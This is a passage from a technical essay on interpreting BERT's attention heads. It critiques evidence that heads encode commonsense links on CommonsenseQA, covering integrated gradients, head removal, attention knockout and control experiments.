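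Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes notes, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.75, compared with 0.40 with equal weights and 0.70 with weights it learned itself. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained whole models that made nearly the same predictions with different weights. These weights differed from the originals less than in Jain and Wallace's experiment, and on three of the four datasets the simple network performed much worse with them than with the original learned weights.

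The percentages from these experiments do not apply to BERT. In the recurrent models, the output layer directly uses the attention-weighted average. BERT has 144 heads and a residual path around each layer's heads, and it makes its prediction from [CLS] alone. Serrano and Smith left models with many heads, or with attention between all pairs of tokens, for others to test. But the effect of mixing is still relevant, since BERT also mixes information between words before most of its heads compute their weights.

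Wiegreffe and Pinter's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations applies to BERT too. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it describes what the model does. The most associated word test measures plausibility, because it compares a head's links with connections that people recorded in ConceptNet.

### Replacing attention with constants

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a later model, DeBERTa, in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* For each head, they averaged the attention weights over many texts and used this average for every input. The weight between two positions no longer depended on the words there, so a head could not attend more to "river" because the answer was "waterfall". They kept the models frozen and trained a classifier on top for each of six tasks.

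Scores fell by an average of 8% from their original values when all heads used constant weights, but changed little when only half did. The models that originally scored highest lost the most, which suggests that they made more use of attention. Hassid and colleagues report individual scores for RoBERTa-base, including a version in which the heads contribute nothing.

| Task | Original | Constant weights | Heads removed |
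|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Identifying parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The average drop looks small partly because some tasks hardly need attention. The last column shows how much of the heads' contribution survives. The heads add 0.35 to the score for finding names, and constant weights preserve 0.32 of that. They add 0.12 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, of which constant weights preserve only 0.03. CommonsenseQA probably resembles this second task more, since the model has to relate an answer to a question. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how much BERT would lose on commonsense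 questions, which Hassid and colleagues did not test. If a model with constant weights did nearly as well on CommonsenseQA, that would be strong evidence that it does not need the links Cui and colleagues measured.

### Link weights as a measure of strength

Researchers have not settled the dispute in general, and many now test each model's weights separately. In *CVTA* (2026), a model that predicts medical measurements over time, hiding the three inputs with the highest weights increased the error, while hiding the three with the lowest had almost no effect. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) found that removing the image regions with the highest weights reduced its model's confidence faster than removing random ones. Both papers treat these results as evidence that their own models' weights are faithful, but neither result shows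 whether BERT's are.

Cui and colleagues' accuracies are still valid descriptions of where BERT's heads direct their attention. When head 9-0 gives "river" far more weight than any other question word, it very likely also takes more from that position than from the others. Comparing the strength of links is riskier, because a weight of 0.2 in a head with long transformed vectors can change a token more than a weight of 0.5 in a head with short ones. The head with the largest link weight may therefore not be the one where the link matters most. Multiplying each weight by the length of its transformed vector would correct for this without retraining, but the result would still describe only one layer. Estimating how much a link contributes to the answer requires accounting for all the later layers, which Cui and colleagues' attribution scores are meant to do.

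## Attribution scores and the removal of heads

A high link weight can go along with BERT's choice even if BERT would make the same choice without the link. Cui and colleagues looked for an effect on the answer by using gradients to estimate how much each attention weight contributes to the output, and by removing whole heads to see how far accuracy fell.

### Integrated gradients, step by step

The gradient of the output with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the output changes as that weight changes. It can be misleading by itself. If a link already has its full effect, changing its weight slightly doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero even though removing the link would lower the score. Integrated gradients avoids this by taking the gradient at many points between no attention and the actual attention. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) applied this method to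 BERT's attention weights in *Self-Attention Attribution*, and Cui and colleagues used essentially the same formula.

Let $A$ be all the attention weights in one layer, $F$ the model's output and $m$ the number of steps. The calculation first multiplies every weight in $A$ by $1/m$, runs the rest of the network and records the gradient for each weight. It repeats this with $2/m$, $3/m$ and so on up to the actual weights, then averages the gradients and multiplies by the weight:

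$$\text{attribution}(\alpha_{ji}) = \alpha_{ji} \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{ji}}\right|_{\frac{k}{m}A}$$

The starting point, or baseline, is zero attention. Hao and colleagues found that 20 steps worked well.

Suppose that a link has a weight of 0.20 and that the score depends on it as $F(\alpha) = 40\alpha - 100\alpha^2$. The gradient is then $40 - 200\alpha$. With four steps:

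| Step | Weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 |

The average gradient is 15, so the attribution score is 15 × 0.20 = 3. With 20 steps it is 3.8, and with more steps it approaches 4, the amount the model's score falls if the weight drops to zero. Someone who used only the gradient at the actual weight, in the last row, would have concluded that the link has no effect.

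With more than one weight, the attribution score no longer equals the effect of removing a link. Suppose the model's output is $100ab$, with weights $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$. The output is 2, and it falls to 0 if either weight is removed. But the method shrinks both weights together, and with enough steps it gives each an attribution score of 1. In general, the attribution scores in a layer add up to the difference between the actual output and the output with no attention in that layer.

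The baseline also never occurs in normal operation. The softmax makes each token's weights sum to 1, whereas at the first of 20 steps they sum to 0.05. BERT was not trained on such states, so the gradients there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) instead disables heads by giving equal weight to every token a head can attend to, so the weights still sum to 1. In a 22-token sequence like the one about the river, BERT's equal weights would be about 0.045. Attribution scores calculated from that baseline would measure the effect of "waterfall" attending to "river" more than to an average token.

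Despite these problems, attribution scores indicate which heads matter better than attention weights do. Hao and colleagues found that links with [SEP] often had large weights but small attribution scores, as expected if its transformed vectors are short. They also removed heads from BERT-base models fine-tuned on four classification tasks. Accuracy fell sharply when they removed the two heads with the highest attribution scores in every layer, while a model that kept only those two heads per layer still performed well. The differences were smaller when they ranked heads by average attention weight. The tasks did not include CommonsenseQA, and the heads that mattered for judging the sentiment of film reviews differed from those that mattered for comparing two sentences.

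### The reported scores in the final layer

Cui and colleagues repeated their comparison of the five candidates using attribution scores instead of attention weights. In the final layer of the fine-tuned model, the model chose the candidate with the highest-scoring link to the question concept 35.67% of the time on average across the twelve heads, with individual heads ranging from 22.93% to 52.14%. For the link to [CLS], used for comparison, the average was 29.83% and the range was 20.14% to 49.61%. The two averages differ by about six points, compared with 27 for attention weights. In four of the twelve heads, the link to [CLS] matched the model's choice more often than the link to the question concept did.

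The paper describes the attribution results as consistent with the attention results. The averages are consistent, but the results for individual heads are not. Head 11-7 has the highest overlap by attention weight but one of the lowest by attribution score (25.98%). Across the twelve heads, the correlation between the two overlap rates is about −0.54. With so few heads, that could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the heads whose links best match the choice are also the ones whose links contribute most to it.

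The method also produces some overlap. For each candidate, the attribution scores in a layer add up to the model's output minus its output with no attention in that layer. If the output without attention is similar for all five candidates, the chosen candidate has the largest total, so its links will tend to have higher scores whichever words they connect, including "waterfall" and "cup".

### Why a final-layer link cannot affect the choice

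There is a more basic difficulty with the final-layer figures. Before normalization, the attention step of the final layer gives [CLS] the vector

$$z_{\text{CLS}} = x_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_i \alpha^{h}_{\text{CLS},i}\, f_h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ on entering the layer and $f_h$ is the transformation that head $h$ applies to it. Everything after this, including the feed-forward network, processes each token separately, and the output layer uses only the result for [CLS]. The candidate's score is therefore a function of $z_{\text{CLS}}$ alone, and the only final-layer attention weights in $z_{\text{CLS}}$ are those *from* [CLS].

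The weight from "waterfall" to "river" occurs only in the corresponding sum for "waterfall". Changing it from 0.12 to 0 would change the final vector of "waterfall" and leave all five candidates' scores exactly as they were:

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial \alpha^{h}_{\text{waterfall},\,\text{river}}} = 0$$

This holds at every step between the baseline and the actual weights, so the attribution score is exactly zero. The same applies to the link from "waterfall" to [CLS], which is also included in the sum for "waterfall". A final-layer link from the answer can correlate with the model's choice but can't cause it. Cui and colleagues say that the two concepts are not directly connected to the output layer, and they consider the correlation more notable for that reason. In the final layer, this link has no indirect connection to the output either.

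Hao and colleagues took this into account when they drew diagrams of how information flows through BERT. They treated [CLS] as the end point, and in the final layer they drew only links from [CLS] to other tokens.

Cui and colleagues' formula therefore would not give the varied figures they report for the model they describe. If all the attribution scores were zero, the five candidates would tie, and a program that always broke ties in favour of the first candidate would produce the same overlap, close to 20%, for every head and both links. Reading the attention matrix the wrong way round would not explain the figures. The link to [CLS] would become one from [CLS] to the answer, which can affect the score, but the other link would run from the question concept to the answer, which still can't affect it.

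Cui and colleagues calculated the scores with Captum, an open-source library. Captum's BERT tutorial shows nonzero attribution scores for final-layer links between ordinary words, but its model marks where an answer starts and ends in a text. That model's output layer uses the final vector of every token, so those links can affect its output. The tutorial also changes the input gradually from padding tokens to the real words, instead of shrinking the attention weights. This second difference would not matter here, because the gradient is zero for any input. Figures like the published ones could come from an earlier layer, or from an output that depends on tokens other than [CLS], but it is unclear from the paper's description what was calculated. The published figures can't be used as evidence that final-layer links contribute to the answer.

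Attention weights in the final layer may still match the choice because they reflect what earlier layers have computed. *PoWER-BERT* (2020) offers some support for this. It found on other tasks that the final prediction could be made from token positions other than [CLS] with little change in accuracy, because the vectors of different tokens come to carry similar information as they pass through the layers.

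### How links in earlier layers can matter

A link from "waterfall" to "river" in the eleventh layer can affect the answer only if [CLS] attends to "waterfall" in the final layer. If the link has a weight of 0.12 and [CLS] gives "waterfall" a weight of 0.05, the product is 0.006, before allowing for what the heads' matrices do to the vectors. Many heads can add such contributions, and a small change can be enough to change a close decision. But Kovaleva and colleagues found that on most of the tasks they studied, [CLS] gave more final-layer attention to [SEP] than to any other token, which leaves less for words such as "waterfall".

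A link in the tenth layer has more ways to reach the answer. The information "waterfall" gets from "river" can go to [CLS] in the eleventh layer, stay at "waterfall" until the final layer, or pass through any of the other 20 tokens in between. The number of routes grows with each earlier layer. Attribution scores suit these layers well because the gradient accounts for every route.

### Removing whole heads

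Cui and colleagues also removed heads from the model by replacing their outputs with zeros. They ranked the heads within each layer by how well each head did when the five candidates were compared by attribution score. Accuracy on the CommonsenseQA development set fell much faster when they removed the highest-ranked heads first than when they started with the lowest-ranked. They concluded that capturing the commonsense link helps guide the model's prediction.

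The test shows that the highly ranked heads matter more to BERT's accuracy, but removing a head removes everything it does. In a 22-token sequence, a head computes 22 × 22 = 484 attention weights. If "waterfall" has two tokens and "river" has one, only two of these weights make up the link, and removing the head also deletes the other 482. In the final layer, any loss of accuracy must be due to the weights from [CLS], which are not part of the link.

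The ranking also has a problem, because attribution scores already contain the gradient of the output. If heads are ranked by their estimated effect on the output, and removing the top ones does the most damage, that mainly confirms that the estimate works. Hao and colleagues got the same pattern without reference to commonsense links. To show that the link to the question concept is special, one would need to rank the heads again by their links to some other word, such as "cup", and find that removing the top heads in that ranking reduces accuracy less. Cui and colleagues also appear to have ranked the heads and measured the damage on the same questions, which would exaggerate the difference somewhat.

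The removal method comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, whose main finding was that most heads can be removed with little effect. Michel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing any single head usually changed accuracy very little and sometimes improved it. They then removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points, and by 0.12 points for the final layer, and none of the changes was statistically significant. This held when they picked the best head on separate data.

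Removing heads throughout the network, starting with those to which the model's error was least sensitive, did not noticeably reduce accuracy until about 40% of them (some 58 of 144) were gone. Accuracy then fell sharply. In a translation system, however, keeping only one head in the last layer that connects the two languages lowered the quality score by 13.56 points, from about 36.

Because of this redundancy, a removal test can miss a head that the model uses for common sense. If several heads connect "waterfall" to "river", removing one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that head.

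### Compensation after removal

Later parts of a network can also change what they do when an earlier part is missing. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect appeared even though the models were trained without dropout. BERT was trained with this method, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce such backups.

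Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head's output is replaced. They first calculated the head's direct effect, which is how much its output by itself raises the score of the correct next word. Then they replaced that output with one from unrelated text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. They found compensation in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. For some words, the score ended up higher than before the replacement.

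Part of the compensation comes from layer normalization rather than from other heads. Layer normalization divides a token's vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing one contribution often shrinks the vector, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and become larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for about 30% of the compensation. Replacing a head's output with zeros, as Michel et al. and Cui et al. did, can distort this step more than replacing it with typical output. For one head in a small model, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been helping to predict that word.

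Specific heads can compensate for removed ones as well. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right name. Three heads copy the name to the output. When these were removed, changes in two later heads, which normally make the copied name less likely, accounted for 39% of the compensation.

All of these models predict the next word, and they place their normalization steps differently from BERT, so the figures do not apply to BERT. But they are a reason not to treat a small drop in accuracy after a head is removed as proof that the head does little in the intact model.

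### Blocking a single link

A more precise test leaves the head in place and blocks only the link. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) calls this attention knockout. The method sets the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero and the remaining weights grow to sum to 1. In the river example, blocking a weight of 0.12 multiplies the remaining weights by 1/0.88, which raises the weight on "water" from 0.11 to 0.125. Integrated gradients starts from all-zero weights, but knockout leaves no token in that state.

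Geva and colleagues gave GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J, unfinished statements such as "Beats Music is owned by", using only cases where the model correctly predicted the next word. They blocked the last token from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in windows of five or nine neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the correct word by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and the effect peaked in earlier layers. Blocking attention can therefore help locate the layers where a link matters.

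It has since become a common tool. *Map the Flow* (2025) uses it to trace how information from a video reaches a model's answer. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses it on multiple-choice prompts, blocking one kind of link at a time, such as from an option's label to the question, and blocking other kinds in the same layers as controls.

*Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the BERT case. One of its prompts describes a festival that needs a presenter on Feng Shui and offers a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. Floro and Benedetto measured how much stronger a model's preference for naming a person is when one option is culturally associated with the topic than when neither is. To find candidate heads, they trained a classifier on the attention weights from the options to the topic, and kept two or three heads per model.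 In those heads only, they then blocked the links from the associated person to the topic. As a control, they blocked the links from the other person instead.

| Model | Change when the associated person's link is blocked (%) | Same, in the version without instruction tuning (%) | Change when the other person's link is blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5 | −9.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2 | −13.8 | +5.6 |
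| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4 | −14.5 | +5.9 |
| Nemo-12B | −12.3 | −17.4 | +5.3 |

The first and last columns are for the instruction-tuned models. Blocking the same links in randomly chosen heads of the same layers had almost no effect, and none of 400 random selections matched the effect of the chosen heads. This is much better evidence that a model uses such links than any of the BERT results, because the intervention changes only the link being tested and the controls rule out general damage. The effect of such links can be modest, however. More than three quarters of the association's influence on the answer remained after the links in the chosen heads were blocked, so most of it must come through other heads or routes.

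Those routes limit what any knockout can show. "Waterfall" can still draw on other positions that hold information about the river when its link to "river" is blocked. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) makes this point about models that answer questions about images. Blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy only from 58.8% to 53.2%, partly because the tokens in between had already copied the question's content. The drop measures what the direct link adds to these other routes.

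In BERT, "river" in the question can also attend to the later option "waterfall", and [CLS] can then attend to "river". The models in the table lack this route because they process text from left to right, so a topic mentioned in the question cannot attend to an option that comes later. For a similar case in a robot-control model, *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocked attention between image and language tokens in both directions. For BERT, a researcher could block each direction separately and then both together.

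On CommonsenseQA, the test would block attention from each of the five candidates to the question concept, in one head, one group of layers or the whole network, and count how many answers change. The natural control would be to block links to another question word with a similar link weight. Blocking the link from the answer in the final layer must leave every score unchanged, so this can be used to check the code. If blocking links to "river" in the first eleven layers changed many more answers than blocking links to "cup", BERT would be using its direct link to the question concept. If both changed about the same number, that link would have no special role in the answer, even if its attention weight were high.

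## Controls that separate knowledge from simpler explanations

BERT's best heads pick out the question concept far more often than uniform chance would predict, but common sense is only one possible reason. A head could pick out "river" because of the word's position in the question, because it is a noun, or because it often appears in the same texts as "waterfall". Part of the score could also come from the network's design, the search for the best head, or training on any task at all. Researchers can test each explanation by changing one factor and keeping the others the same. Cui and colleagues ran a separate check only for co-occurrence, but researchers working on other relations have developed controls for the remaining explanations.

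### Position and word class

In tests of grammar, the usual control for position is a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used a finer control when searching two small language models for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. When the deciding word comes just before the ambiguous one, a head that always attends to the previous word looks like one of these heads. The study therefore subtracted each head's general attention to the previous word from its attention to the deciding word, and corrected for the number of heads and training stages tested. In the larger model, 11 heads still favoured the deciding word. A similar control for CommonsenseQA could subtract the attention a head usually gives to a question word at the same distance from the answer.

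Pande and colleagues based their significance test on a score that compares a head's attention to a set of target tokens with its attention in general:

$$\beta = \frac{\text{average weight on the target tokens}}{\text{average weight on all tokens}}$$

In a 22-token sequence, a link weight of 0.12 from "waterfall" to "river" gives a score of 2.6. A head was assigned a role only if its mean score over 1,000 inputs was significantly above 3. A head with a mean of 3.3 and a standard deviation of 6 would just fail this test, because its standard error is 0.19 and its mean is only 1.6 standard errors above 3.

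This test would prevent a few extreme questions from making a head appear to specialise in commonsense links. It would not rule out position or word class as explanations, because a head that favours nouns would also appear to attend to question concepts. The reported results have this problem, as the scores for nearby words and for grammatically related words had correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the task.

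A researcher might try to separate such properties statistically, by estimating how much of a link weight depends on distance, word class and rarity. This is difficult when the properties are correlated, as they often are in question concepts. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, had this problem with a score meant to locate the heads behind biased answers. Across the heads of Qwen-2.5-7B, the bias score had a correlation of −0.95 with a score for response length, and four other correlational checks also supported length as the explanation. Alam then asked the model the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the heads' scores, so the length explanation was wrong.

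Alam could not tell whether the heads responded to bias or to the mention of a social group, because biased answers named a group and fair ones almost never did. The river question has the same problem as long as "river" is both the question concept and the obvious topic. Replacing "river" with another noun is more informative than any statistical correction.

### Co-occurrence

Cui and colleagues counted how often words appear together in one million English Wikipedia documents. For each answer, they found the question word that appears with it most often. This word was the question concept in only 1.85% of cases, which they took as partial evidence that strong links do not depend on superficial association.

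The figure is far below the 10.53% that a random choice of question word would give, which suggests that the counts mostly picked out common words. Nearly every document that contains "waterfall" also contains "a". A better measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of shared documents with the number expected if the two words were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{N \, n_{xy}}{n_x \, n_y}$$

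Here $N$ is the total number of documents, $n_x$ and $n_y$ are the numbers of documents that contain words $x$ and $y$, and $n_{xy}$ is the number that contain both. In this invented example, 2,000 of one million documents contain "waterfall".

| Question word | Documents with the word | Also containing "waterfall" | Expected if unrelated | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 990,000 | 1,990 | 1,980 | 0.01 |
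| river | 60,000 | 1,200 | 120 | 3.32 |
| cup | 80,000 | 100 | 160 | −0.68 |

"A" ranks first by raw counts, but "river" ranks first by PMI. A head that had learned only which words occur together would therefore get this question right, even though co-occurrence would seem to be ruled out if we checked only raw counts. Whereas raw counts favor common words, PMI can overrate rare ones. A word found in only ten documents, one of which happens to mention waterfalls, would get a PMI of 5.6 and rank above "river", so researchers should exclude words with very low counts.

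The second check compared how often each of the five candidates co-occurs with the question concept. The right answer co-occurred most often in 18.2% of questions, slightly below the 20% expected by chance. Cui and colleagues concluded that superficial patterns alone cannot solve CommonsenseQA. Raw counts distort this comparison too, since they favour common candidates such as "bridge" over rarer ones such as "waterfall".

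The check shows that raw co-occurrence is a poor way to find the right answer, but BERT's heads often attend most to a wrong one, possibly because it co-occurs with the question concept. One could test this by counting how often a head's most associated target is the candidate with the highest PMI, whether or not that candidate is right. The same comparison would work within a question. If a head attends more to "water" than to "river" whenever "water" has the higher PMI with the answer, its attention tracks association rather than the ConceptNet relation.

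### Familiar pairs in tests of grammar

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks*, found that attention heads can also score well on grammar tests because the word pairs are familiar. They added two controls. The first changes the form of one word, so that "members introduced legislation" becomes "members introduction legislation", which breaks the grammar but keeps the association between the words. The second pairs a word with a random, unrelated word from the same sentence and labels the pair as if it had the grammatical relation being tested. They then lowered the rank of any head that scored well on these false examples.

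Ma and colleagues applied the controls to four ways of ranking heads. Two look for the highest attention, as Cui and colleagues did. The other two mask one word and look for the word whose attention pattern changes most. In each pair, one method uses only attention weights and the other also uses vector length. To see which heads generalise, Ma and colleagues replaced words in the test sentences with others of the same class that occur with their partners fewer than five times in Wikipedia. The table shows how often BERT's top five heads ranked the right word in their top three.

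| Method | Rare pairs, no controls (%) | Rare pairs, both controls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest attention weight | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Highest attention, with vector length | 40.3 | 48.8 |
| Change after masking | 54.4 | 60.4 |
| Change after masking, with vector length | 58.7 | 77.1 |
| Average | 48.7 | 57.9 |

The average gain is 9.17 points, and half of it comes from the last method. For the method closest to the most-associated-word test, the gain is 3.8 points. With the controls, scores on ordinary sentences rose slightly.

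The results for ungrammatical sentences are more worrying. Without controls, the top heads by attention weight found the partner word in 67.8% of these sentences and in 54.0% of the grammatical ones. With both controls, the figures were 53.4% and 55.0%. The two sets may not contain exactly the same sentences, and a reader can still guess what "members introduction legislation" means. But heads that do equally well with and without correct grammar are probably responding to the words themselves.

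With controls, the four methods also agreed more about which heads matter. Without them, rankings by highest attention and by masking were almost unrelated in BERT, with correlations of at most 0.25, and the controls raised agreement by at least 0.10. Agreement does not prove that the methods found the right heads, but disagreement means at least one method is wrong. The controls also made rankings more stable across kinds of text. When Ma and colleagues divided the sentences by length, number of clauses and distance between the linked words, the correlations between rankings were 0.75 to 0.96 with controls and far lower without them.

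Without controls, more of the top heads were in the lowest layers. Ma and colleagues suspect that these heads respond to familiar word pairs because they are close to the word vectors. The same may be true of the first-layer head that found the question concept in 46.16% of Cui and colleagues' cases. To test this, a commonsense control has to break the relation while keeping the grammar. Changing a word's form would not break it, since "waterfalls" are found on rivers as much as a "waterfall" is.

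### Untrained networks

Cui and colleagues did not run their tests on an untrained BERT. Zhao, Brahman and colleagues (2022) made the nearest comparison in *Revisiting Generative Commonsense Reasoning*, using BART, a related network that both reads and writes text. BART had to write a sensible sentence from three to five concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw". They looked for heads in which one concept gives its highest weight to a related one, and compared a BART with random weights, the original trained BART, and a BART fine-tuned on the task. For each of the ten relations they tested, the best score was lowest in the random network and highest in the fine-tuned one.

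The comparison therefore shows that training matters and that BART's design and the small number of concepts don't produce the whole effect. The small number does make high scores easy, because a head choosing at random among two to four other concepts would be right 25% to 50% of the time. The best fine-tuned score for verbs and their objects, 84.0%, should be judged against that baseline.

It is less clear that these relations are commonsense. Zhao and colleagues decided against ConceptNet because its triples leave out context. For example, a dog can be caught, but if there is a frisbee, the dog probably does the catching. They instead used grammatical relations from sentences that people had written with the same concepts, such as "frisbee" as the object of "catch". A head could find many of these relations by encoding only that nouns tend to be the objects of verbs. Zhao and colleagues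 also had no control task for the fine-tuning.

A network can be "untrained" in several ways, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing the comparison to fit the question. A network with entirely random weights shows what the design produces without training. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising everything else shows what those vectors contribute. Randomising one layer, or using a copy of the network from early in training, tests something narrower. Keeping the word vectors would be especially useful for the first-layer head. If randomly chosen query and key matrices also led to "river" about 46% of the time, the head would need no learned link between the two words to produce that result.

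Recent work on sparse autoencoders gives reason to take such comparisons seriously. These tools divide a network's internal vectors into many features that people hope to interpret. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from trained and randomised language models got similar scores on a standard automatic test of interpretability. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. When the researchers used the features to change the model's output, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

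An untrained network can also do well because the test is too easy. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) trained classifiers to read grammatical labels from the vectors of BERT and of randomised copies. On one dataset for dividing sentences into phrases, a classifier could get 89.9% of the test items right by remembering their labels from training. When they removed these items, accuracy fell by 12% with BERT's vectors and by 25% with those from a randomised copy. The drop was larger for the randomised network on 11 of 17 datasets. Similar scores for trained and untrained networks are therefore a reason to check the test items before concluding that training added nothing.

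### Choosing the heads

Choosing the best of 144 heads is mainly a problem for small groups of questions, where a simple formula for the best score expected by luck may fail. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) avoids the formula by shuffling the labels many times, recording the best score of any head each time, and using the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. In Qwen-7B, the threshold was 0.821 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and the best head scored 0.840 with the real labels. That head failed another threshold, 0.924, calculated from the mean and standard deviation of its own shuffled scores. A few extreme values had inflated the standard deviation.

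For the most associated word test, one could mark a random noun in each question as the concept, find the best head, and repeat this a thousand times. In "Where would I not want a fox?", "fox" is the only noun and would be marked every time, so finding it would not help a head beat the random runs. The real best head would beat them only if it selected the question concept over other nouns.

Researchers can also choose heads on some items and test them on others. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses separate trials for selection and evaluation. CommonsenseQA would need a split by question concept, because several questions can share a concept, such as rivers.

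A test that removes chosen heads should also remove random sets of similar heads as a control. Cui and colleagues ranked heads within each layer, which controls for layer, but they compared the top-ranked heads only with the bottom-ranked ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) drew 20 random sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, and another 20 that also matched their general level of attention to the image. Twenty sets of each kind were too few because the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Correcting for the 12 settings tested would require a p-value of about 0.004, which takes at least 239 random sets. A single random set is even less adequate, since results with random sets in Alam's experiments ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 on a scale from 0 to 1.

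### Training on any task

Cui and colleagues credited fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA with strengthening commonsense links, but they did not compare it with fine-tuning on anything else. In *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, Zhao and Bethard (2020) show how important that comparison is.

They studied negation. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", the word "not" is the cue, and everything except "and" falls within its scope. They hypothesized that some heads mark the scope, with each word inside it giving its highest attention weight to the cue. They scored heads by F1, which combines the share of the words a head marks that are in scope with the share of in-scope words that it marks.

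Before fine-tuning, the best head of BERT-base, 8-4, had an F1 of 53.8. Always attending to the word at the best fixed distance gave 20.4. Treating every word as in scope gave 50.7, only slightly lower than the head, but 76.2% of the words the head marked were in scope, compared with 34.0% for this rule. In a statistical model of the head's attention that included both scope and distance from the cue, scope accounted for about 140 times as much variation as distance. Head 8-4 was also the best head on a second dataset, which consisted of reviews instead of Sherlock Holmes stories and marked scope by different rules.

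Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned each model ten times on each of two tasks and measured the heads again. In the first task, the model had to label the words in the scope of a negation. For the second, a control, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed label of "in" or "out", so a model could succeed only by memorising the labels. BERT-base learned both tasks, with an F1 of 92.8 on negation and an accuracy of 95.9% on the control.

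| Heads measured | F1 before fine-tuning | After the control task | After the negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, head 8-4 | 53.8 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| BERT-base, average head | 9.0 | 9.0 | 11.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, average head | 12.1 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| BERT-large, average head | 5.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, average head | 9.4 | 11.5 | 13.2 |

In the two base models, only training on negation raised the scores. In BERT-large, the average rose from 5.9 to 8.0 after training on negation and to 8.3 after training on the control task, so the gain from negation is not evidence for the hypothesis. RoBERTa-large gained more from negation than from the control, but the difference was not significant. The large models did at least as well as the base models on the negation task itself, so they probably represent scope in some other way.

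The gains in BERT-base were largest in layers 6 to 10 and spread over many heads, not concentrated in those that were already good at negation. After training on negation, the rank correlation between the heads' scores on the stories and on the reviews rose from 0.42 to 0.52, but after the control task it was 0.41. This suggests that BERT-base learned something about negation in general.

A similar check across datasets, using Cui and colleagues' own results, is less favorable to them. The table compares their results for CommonsenseQA with those for the Wikipedia and Open Mind Common Sense sentences.

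| Text | Average head before (%) | Average head after (%) | Best head before (%) | Best head after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 12.38 | 17.35 | 46.82 | 49.22 |
| Open Mind Common Sense | 37.82 | 39.52 | 88.48 | 89.14 |
| Wikipedia | 13.19 | 13.48 | 40.24 | 43.53 |

The average rose by five points on the quiz but by only 0.3 points on Wikipedia. If training had strengthened links between related concepts wherever they occur, the averages should have risen more evenly. Most of the change seems to be in how BERT processes a question followed by an answer, although the best head improved by 3.3 points on Wikipedia.

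A control for CommonsenseQA could closely follow Zhao and Bethard's. It would give each answer concept a fixed random number and count the candidate with the highest number in each question as correct. BERT can learn this by memorising answers and ignoring the questions. But a rise on the real task and not on this one could mean only that BERT had learned to compare the answer with the question. A second control should therefore require that comparison but no common sense. For example, each training question could include an added sentence, such as "The word is pebble", that names a random candidate as the correct answer. If training on this task also raised the average on the original questions to about 17%, there would be no reason to credit commonsense links.

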